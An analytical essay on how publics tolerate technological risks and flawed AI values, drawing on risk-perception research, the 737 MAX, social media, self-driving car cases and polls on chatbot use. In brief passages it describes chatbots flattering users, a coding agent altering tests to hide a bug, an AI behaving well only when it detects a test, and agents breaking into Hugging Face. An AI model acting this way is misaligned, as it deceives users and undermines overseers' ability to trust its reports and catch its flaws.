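In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk people accept. Starr assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial, error and correction, so past death rates reveal what people will accept. Starr compared activities that people choose, such as skiing, with risks they cannot easily avoid, and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when they choose it. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

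Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed the same data and found that the data don't support such exact rules. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, so twice the benefit would justify only about 3.5 times the risk. The curve for involuntary risks had just four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. Without that point, the best fit was a sixth power, so twice the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. The two fitted lines also cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risk. Otway and Cohen accept that choice and personal control matter, but they consider any particular number speculative.

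More fundamentally, death rates don't show what people knew or wanted. Americans drove dangerous cars for decades before Nader persuaded them that manufacturers could have built safer ones, and Starr's method would count all that driving as acceptance of the danger.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to evaluate 30 activities and technologies and say how much safer each would have to become to be acceptable. The participants judged about half the risks too high. They accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but the correlation was modest, at 0.31 to 0.42.

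Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online. Participants ranked the risks in much the same order as in the original study, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. They also said motor vehicles would need to be about five to eight times safer to be acceptable, although Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. The apparent gap between stated and revealed tolerance is wide, but the measure is rough, because participants also judged smoking to be close to safe enough already and said skiing needed to be at least seven times safer.

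The character of a risk predicts people's reactions better than the number of deaths does. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic emphasised dread and unfamiliarity. People dread risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while unfamiliar risks are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood. Nuclear power scores high on both. League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, it scored highest for dread and lowest for personal control. Slovic also argued that people treat accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident suggests that something worse could follow.

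Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that the highest tolerable risk of death is one in 1,000 a year for workers, and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. It considers a risk of one in a million a year very low, and treats risks at or below that level as broadly acceptable. For a single major industrial site, it considers an accident that would kill at least 50 people intolerable if the estimated chance is more than one in 5,000 a year.

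Road crashes kill about one American in 8,700 each year. That is slightly above HSE's limit for the public, although drivers have partly chosen the risk. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", because public concern often matters far more. In Britain in the late 1990s, for example, gas killed only about one person in 1.5 million a year, but the public was still concerned, particularly when landlords endangered tenants to avoid paying for simple safety checks. People may object to even a small risk if someone imposes it on them to save money.

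### The Boeing 737 MAX

People dread plane crashes too, but regulators didn't ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. The plane burned less fuel than older 737s. It also had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people.

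The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, MCAS contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so two days after that.

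Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and made it easier for pilots to override. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, and Ryanair ordered 75 more within weeks. Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft that December. MCAS was designed for the intended goal but acted on false data, which makes its flaw different from a flaw in values. Boeing's conduct was a separate complaint, and in 2021 the company admitted that two employees had deceived regulators about the software.

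### Social media

Social media is the closest precedent for AI systems with value flaws, because the main complaint is about what platforms optimize for. Platforms choose posts and videos partly by predicting what will keep people watching, clicking or replying. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a recommendation system does what its owner, Mark, wants at the expense of other people.

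There is some direct evidence that what engages users isn't always in their interest. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The system favoured emotional posts that were hostile to political opponents, but users didn't prefer the political posts it selected.

People kept using social media despite its harms. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave. Many were apparently using it because they didn't want to be left out. Judged by their behavior, their tolerance for TikTok was high, even though they would have preferred a world without it.

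Researchers disagree about the harm social media does to young people. A 2023 review by the US National Academies concluded that the evidence didn't show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, although it can harm some individuals. A 1996 US statute has also made it hard to sue social media companies, because it shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

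Plaintiffs have therefore sued over the design of the platforms. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Google's YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that Meta had lost a separate case in New Mexico the day before. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that both companies had appealed by mid-July, so the outcome isn't final.

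The jury awarded $6 million, an amount Meta alone took in about every 19 minutes in 2024. The verdict matters more for its possible effect on the many similar lawsuits. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) is sceptical of the verdict but still accuses Meta of putting growth metrics ahead of user safety. Some governments have also acted without waiting for the courts. In December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts.

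### When tolerance lasts

These societies' responses depended on more than how useful the technology was. They tolerated harm longest when it affected people one at a time and came from something familiar that they had chosen to use, as with cars and social media. Nuclear reactors don't fit this description, and the public has often had little tolerance for them even though they cause few deaths.

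The rules tended to change once people could connect the harm to something the maker could have done differently. Nader made that connection for cars, and the second plane crash made it hard to dismiss the first as an isolated accident. It also mattered whether people had alternatives. Patients could switch from Vioxx to another painkiller, and airlines could fly other planes, but few Americans could manage without a car. When a product was hard to replace or easy to repair, governments usually required safety improvements and let people keep using it.

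These are only five famous cases, mostly American. They exclude products that companies abandoned before anyone was hurt, and harms that nobody has yet traced to their cause. Still, they suggest that flattering chatbots could remain popular for a long time because, like social media, they are familiar and pleasant and mostly harm one person at a time. An AI system that caused a sudden disaster would probably provoke a reaction more like the one to Fukushima.

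### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Copies of an AI system can all fail at once. If 10,000 human bookkeepers each had a one in 10,000 chance per day of making a ruinous mistake, their clients would suffer about one such mistake a day. If 10,000 copies of one AI system replaced them, with the same daily chance but all making the mistake on the same day, the average harm would be unchanged. But the system would run for about 27 years on average before ruining 10,000 clients at once, and regulators who judged it by its record would have no warning.

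The 737 MAX carried a milder form of this risk, since every plane had the same software but a sensor had to fail before the software caused harm. The harm from AI flattery builds up across separate conversations, more like the harm from Vioxx, which built up across patients.

Vioxx also shows how long a harm can stay hidden from the people it affects. But the drug acted the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Carlsmith warns that a capable AI system might behave well only when it detects a test, so even a careful trial could miss its flawed values.

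Experience may be less reassuring with AI than with cars. Cars became safer over the decades, and a good record for one year's models was useful evidence about the next. A more capable AI system may find ways to exploit its training signal that a weaker one would have missed, as with the circling boat, so its predecessor's good record may be weak evidence that it is safe. But greater ability can also reduce a flaw. For example, a system that knows the facts better may flatter less.

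The best reason for optimism is that developers can correct software quickly. A recalled car stays dangerous until its owner brings it in, and airlines waited 20 months for the repaired Boeing 737 MAX. In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and an update can spread a new flaw as quickly as it fixes an old one. Social media companies could also have changed their ranking systems quickly, but had little reason to because engagement brought in advertising revenue.

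## Are machines forgiven less readily than people?

Unlike a painkiller or a reactor, an AI system often does work that a person could do, so its users can judge its failings by the standard they apply to people, or by a stricter or looser one. In experiments, people often stop relying on a machine after seeing it make a mistake, but a machine's moral failings tend to anger them less than a person's.

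### Seeing a machine make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school. The task was to predict how well each applicant had later done relative to classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. First, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. After each prediction they learned the true result. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction that came close enough.

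Betting on the model earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person. It also happened when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts. The model did better for 83% of them, yet those people were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a person make larger errors didn't make participants similarly reluctant to bet on people.

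The effect isn't always large. In the biggest experiment, some participants expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would. In this group, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a common explanation for why a machine's mistakes count for more, which is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign that the machine doesn't work but put a person's error down to circumstances. Participants in the airline task did expect too much. Those with no experience of it thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed six. But they also expected people to get about 17 right, and people got two. Seeing people fall short reduced confidence in them in only one of the four experiments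 that tested this, while seeing the model fall short reduced confidence in it every time.

### Before anyone has seen a mistake

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise their guess. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

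$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the algorithm's advice, and 30% of the way toward other people's. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 on the algorithm's advice, but only to about 154 on other people's. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether two strangers would like each other. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment about strangers, on average they expected participants to trust the algorithm less than other people.

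In another experiment, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. A group of 70 national security professionals was harder to persuade. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the algorithm's advice.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Logg and colleagues measured people's preferences before anyone had seen the algorithm fail. They also note that participants in the earlier experiments who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start with considerable trust in a machine and lose it when they see an error.

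People's lower tolerance for machine errors is a weak defence against value flaws, because users may never see those flaws as errors. Participants in the forecasting experiments learned the right answer after every prediction. When a chatbot praises a plan for a bad restaurant, the user gets no such correction and may blame the location if the restaurant closes a year later. People are also more forgiving when they have control over the output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, and chatbot users can edit or reject the output.

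### Do the two findings fit together?

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies, with about 82,000 participants, to try to reconcile the research. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and also think the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. If one random person rated the AI and another rated the human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time when both conditions held and about 36% of the time otherwise. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people tend to favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it.

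Some medical evidence counts against the claim that people need more than better performance to prefer AI. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments from which earlier researchers had concluded that patients always want a human. Patients did prefer a human when the two had equal track records, but they clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. A proven advantage may therefore sometimes outweigh patients' wish for individual attention.

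Aversion to AI also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers two decades of experiments with about 76,000 participants, reports an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, but close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic experiments. Familiarity or better AI could explain the trend.

People may treat machines better than their opinions of them suggest. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 results on robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. Customers were often sceptical of the machines, but they chose them and bought from them about as readily as they did with people. Advice may be an exception. A review described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found no clear preference when people only judged advice, but a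 preference for human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. That preference was weaker when the decision mattered less to them, which may be why it doesn't show up in ordinary purchases.

Even recent experiments can make aversion to AI advice look stronger than it is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on a task where an AI system gave advice. The cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. People also discount advice from one another, typically moving only 30 to 35% of the way towards it, according to estimates cited by Logg and colleagues. They may therefore reject good advice from a machine for reasons that have little to do with its being a machine.

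### When the failing is moral

In all these experiments the machine was meant to do the right thing and sometimes failed. Discrimination is closer to a value flaw, because it is a lasting tendency to treat people in a way that few would defend. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether moral outrage depends on who discriminates. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening systematically gave women lower ratings. Half were told the screener was a human resources specialist, and half that it was a self-learning algorithm.

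Participants rated their outrage at 73 out of 100 when a person had discriminated and 61 when the algorithm had. They also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced, at 59 compared with 75 for the person, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. People seem to have been less angry at the algorithm because they didn't think it disliked women. The statistics can't prove that this was the cause, since the researchers measured both attitudes in the same questionnaire. The first 240 participants gave an inconclusive result, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit about 800 in total.

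The result held up in five more experiments by the same team, one of them with 1,503 people in Britain, which covered discrimination by race, age and sex. In all five, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, it was largest for those who said they knew most about AI.

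For value flaws, these findings may matter more than all the research on mistakes. People judge a wrongdoer largely by motive, because a motive suggests what the person will do next. If a programmer secretly changed a test to hide a bug, a manager would wonder what else the programmer had lied about. A coding agent that does the same can seem to have merely malfunctioned. But if training has rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means, it is likely to cheat again wherever cheating is easy. People who see no motive in a machine may therefore underestimate how widespread the problem is.

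For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues asked Americans to judge the same actions by a person or a machine in dozens of scenarios. They found that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that is right, a machine with bad dispositions will provoke little anger until it does visible damage.

Weaker outrage could also weaken legal accountability. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. If juries responded the same way, developers would have less incentive to look for flaws.

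Still, a company can't count on an algorithm to shield it from outrage. In one experiment, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination. Beforehand, the rating was 24 when the company used an algorithm to screen applicants and 11 when it used a person. Afterwards the ratings were 65 and 60, which was not a reliable difference. The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible, but participants had been angrier at that company to begin with. They were also more outraged when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism, presumably because they could see a human motive behind the discrimination. By the same reasoning, people might resent a flattering chatbot much more if they believed its developer had made it flatter them to keep them subscribing.

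All these scenarios involved hiring software, which has no personality. A chatbot speaks in the first person and apologises when challenged, so users may find it easier to attribute motives to it. They may then judge it more as they would a person.

### How safe is safe enough?

Self-driving cars are the best test of these findings outside the laboratory, because regulators can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Supporters of the technology also face a difficult task, because *Not all AI is created equal* found more negative reactions to AI in transport and public safety than in business, and Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged machines more harshly when the harm was physical.

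*How safe is safe enough?* by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants. Most people were reluctant to switch to a self-driving car unless it was far safer than the average human driver. Shariff and colleagues attribute this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

People who believe they drive more safely than average demand more safety from a self-driving car. Suppose the average driver's crash rate is 1, and a driver named Anna believes hers is 0.5. A self-driving car with 20% fewer crashes than average has a rate of 0.8, so Anna would think that switching to it would raise her risk by 60%. The car would need to halve the average crash rate to match the rate she believes she has, and cut it by 60% to be 20% safer than that.

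Anna could be right, because a small number of drunk, reckless or inexperienced drivers cause a large share of crashes. If 10% of drivers caused half of all crashes and everyone drove the same distance, the other 90% would crash at 0.56 times the average rate. Most people would then be safer than average, though they couldn't all be safer than most other drivers.

A robotaxi passenger would otherwise be driven by a stranger. Logg and colleagues' results suggest that people will accept a machine more readily in place of a stranger than in place of themselves, so robotaxis may meet less resistance than privately owned self-driving cars.

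Survey answers about exactly how safe a technology should be deserve some suspicion. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. But Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the Americans they surveyed also wanted ordinary motor vehicles, which Americans drive every day, to be several times safer than they are.

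### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argue in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that such high standards would cost lives. They modelled hundreds of possible futures in which the United States allowed self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Over the long run, the 10% rule saved the most lives in every future they examined, and in many the advantage was more than half a million lives.

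Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary driving kills 40,000 people a year, and that self-driving cars that are 10% safer could take over a fifth of that driving for the next ten years. Releasing them now would save 800 lives a year, or 8,000 in total. Waiting ten years for cars that are 90% safer would save nobody in the meantime. Early release may also speed up improvement, since engineers can learn from driving on real roads.

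The conclusion depends on how the public reacts to early crashes. Suppose the better cars will do half of all driving and save 18,000 lives a year. If anger over the early crashes delayed them by six months, the delay would cause 9,000 deaths, more than the early release prevented. Intolerance of machines may be irrational, but a regulator who wants to save lives has to allow for it.

Regulators also can't easily tell when a car has become 10% safer. Kalra showed in earlier work with Susan Paddock that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no worse than human drivers'. The calculation divides 3 (roughly the natural logarithm of 20) by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Few companies could drive that far before selling rides, so the public has to accept some uncertainty if it wants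 the cars.

An average can hide who bears the risk, too. A car could reduce total deaths while killing slightly more pedestrians.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

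Cruise told journalists that its car had braked hard, but didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise hadn't shown it that part of the video at their first meeting. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had connection problems, and that they hadn't described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

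Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned within a month. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the road safety agency NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and another $500,000 after admitting to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, stopped funding it that December.

### Waymo

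Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had permission to run the same kind of service in the same city and kept growing. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The 56.7 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.7 deaths over that distance at the 2024 national rate.

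Waymo's cars have made mistakes that a careful human wouldn't make. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after several had hit gates and chains. That autumn its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Austin school district reported at least 19 cases, some after Waymo thought it had fixed the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo issued another recall in December. The recalls were software updates, so the cars stayed on the road.

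In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. It said publicly that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo still had its California permits in February 2026, despite this collision and the school bus incidents, and reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas that month.

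A year earlier, only 13% of American drivers surveyed by the motoring organisation AAA had said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten had said they were afraid to ride in one. Waymo needs only a small minority of people to be willing to ride, so its popularity is consistent with the survey. But people who don't ride in its cars still share the road with them, and their objections hadn't been strong enough to stop the company.

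### Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot requires a human driver to supervise it, which makes blame harder to assign. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot bent down to find a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Participants in experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) likewise blamed the human more than the car when both had made a mistake.

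Even so, the jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Only $43 million was Tesla's share of compensation for the harm, and the other $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had failed to hand over crash data, which their own expert then recovered from the car. Tesla said it hadn't hidden the data deliberately. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

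An earlier Tesla case comes closer to a value flaw, because the cars were doing what Tesla intended when they broke the law. The company had programmed a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to roll slowly through some stop signs when no other traffic was near. Human drivers do the same thing all the time, usually without consequences. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes or injuries, yet in early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature. The regulator was stricter with the machine than the police are with people. Being strict was easier because the behaviour was an explicit setting in the software, so nobody could dismiss it as an accident and an update could remove it.

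### Harm or candour?

Harm alone can't explain these outcomes. The woman in San Francisco survived, and a human driver had started the accident, but Cruise lost its permits and then its business. Benavides Leon died, and Tesla went on selling cars with Autopilot. Waymo kept operating its cars after they endangered schoolchildren.

Companies' candour explains more of the reaction to them. After Cruise's omission, the issue was no longer just one manoeuvre but whether regulators could believe anything the company told them. Waymo avoided that by promptly reporting the incident involving the child in Santa Monica. In Tesla's case, punitive damages made up more than 80% of the award. California's DMV also threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because its marketing overstated what the cars could do. It dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot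 in the state.

Waymo had a better safety record than Cruise, so candour wasn't the only difference between them. The DMV had already told Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and NHTSA was investigating how its cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had described the dragging at once, though it would probably have regained them more easily. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so those who ruled against Tesla may have been punishing the design of Autopilot as much as the way Tesla described it.

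Regulators could discover Cruise's omission because the car's cameras had filmed the dragging and federal rules required the company to report the crash. The equivalent evidence of a chatbot's flattery is in millions of private conversations, which its developer stores and outsiders rarely see.

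## Do users leave an AI system whose values they distrust?

In polls in the United States and Britain, many people who are uneasy about AI say they use it anyway. This doesn't settle whether they tolerate flawed values, because most of the questions are about the pace of progress, privacy or accuracy. Experiments on flattery and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o give more direct evidence.

### Low opinions and rising use

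Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, a report by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. They found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. But 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. Over the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad.

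The growth in use may be even larger than it looks, because people who had tried a chatbot once and given up could have said yes in 2024, when the question was whether they had ever used one. The 2026 question was whether they ever use one.

About six in ten Americans weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. ChatGPT use still grew from 34% of adults to 44% in a year, which suggests that people don't generally avoid products from companies they distrust.

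Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each, although the wording affected how many people took a middle position. The February survey came before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the break-in can't explain the pessimism.

Britain looks similar. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five weren't fans of the large AI companies.

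Elsewhere, people who use AI heavily often like it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a study in 37 countries by the polling company Gallup, commissioned by Microsoft, which sells AI products. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Singapore, 46% of people used AI daily, and 77% of those who had heard of it thought it would help their country. Only 36% of Americans thought it would mostly help theirs.

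Gallup also found that frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry about it less. Diego-Rosell said in an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that the data couldn't show whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or comfortable people use it more. Gallup's measure of trust covered only whether people trusted AI to give accurate information, and someone could trust a chatbot's facts but still doubt that it serves their interests.

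### Are the worried people and the users the same people?

Going by the American figures, some people who worry about AI use it anyway. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, the two groups add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must belong to both. That is about a quarter of all chatbot users, and the true share could be much higher.

The overlap between using chatbots and thinking AI is advancing too quickly is larger among young people. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that at least 61% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. Since 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, at least 27% of that age group do both, or about four in ten of its chatbot users. Adults under 30 are also the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting AI to harm society and 14% expecting it to help.

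Gallup found that 74% of Americans were worried about AI, as were 68% of those who used it every day, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

Part of the gap between opinion and use arises because the people who worry about AI are not always the people who use it. In the US, 68% of women think AI is advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men, and 20% of women use chatbots every day, compared with 27% of men. But these differences are too small to explain why so many worried people use AI.

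### Private benefits and public worries

A better explanation is that people use chatbots for their own benefit and worry about AI's effects on others. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only users could give either answer, so the 30% amounts to about six in ten users. People were also less likely to expect AI to affect them badly (31%) than to expect it to affect society badly (40%).

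*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults. Among the 1,163 who used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had worsened it. Yet 55% of all adults surveyed weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. Many seem to believe that AI harms other people's thinking more than their own.

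Someone who expects AI to harm society has little reason to give it up alone, just like the client in Grace's example who hires a cheap AI lawyer. They might even vote for strict rules on AI and still use a chatbot.

If people use chatbots for private benefit, they should leave when the benefit disappears, and many do. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users had entirely abandoned a particular chatbot because it performed poorly or was inaccurate. In the same survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated when using a chatbot. These people were still using at least one AI system, though perhaps not the one they felt had manipulated them.

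This is consistent with experiments in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but flawed values may not make a chatbot's answers look bad.

### Do users have anywhere else to go?

People sometimes put up with a product because they can't replace it, as Americans did with dangerous cars. Most chatbot users face no such obstacle. Rainie and Anderson found that 41% of adults had used at least two chatbots in the past week, and switching can take less than a minute.

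Switching helps only if another chatbot lacks the flaw. Users who want fewer factual errors can compare answers, as 46% told Rainie and Anderson they do, but those who want less flattery may find that every popular chatbot flatters. Leaving may also be harder than expected from the survey figures for someone who has grown attached to a chatbot's manner or stored months of conversations with it.

Pressure at work seems to explain only a little. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work, and some of them presumably had employers who expected it. But Rainie and Anderson found that 55% of ChatGPT's users used it only for personal reasons, 39% for both personal and business reasons, and 6% only for business. Employers may matter more for Microsoft's Copilot, the only major chatbot that most people didn't use mainly for personal purposes. These answers wouldn't reveal subtler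 pressure, such as a freelancer's fear of working more slowly than competitors.

### The half who stay away

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and some may avoid them because of AI's flaws. For *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
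| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others would judge them | 3% | 11% |

None of the five reasons in the survey was that a chatbot might flatter, manipulate or pursue the wrong goals. Concern about personal information comes closest, since it involves distrust of what a company will do with its power over users. But people can worry about privacy without having any view of the chatbot's values. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many people avoid chatbots because they distrust the chatbots' values.

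Usage by age gives some reason to doubt that distrust keeps many people away from AI. Young adults are more pessimistic about AI than people aged 65 or over, yet 66% of them use chatbots, compared with 23% of the older group. Habit and familiarity probably affect use more than judgements about AI's values do.

Most non-users don't expect to change their minds soon. Only 5% thought they were very or extremely likely to use a chatbot in the next year, another 16% thought it somewhat likely, and 67% thought it unlikely. But some people who don't use chatbots still use AI in other forms. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while only 49% use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults, or more than a fifth of non-users, read the summaries without using a chatbot.

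### What happens when a chatbot takes your side

The polls show how people feel about AI in general. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a particular value flaw, flattery, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They measured it in commercial and open models, then tested its effects on people.

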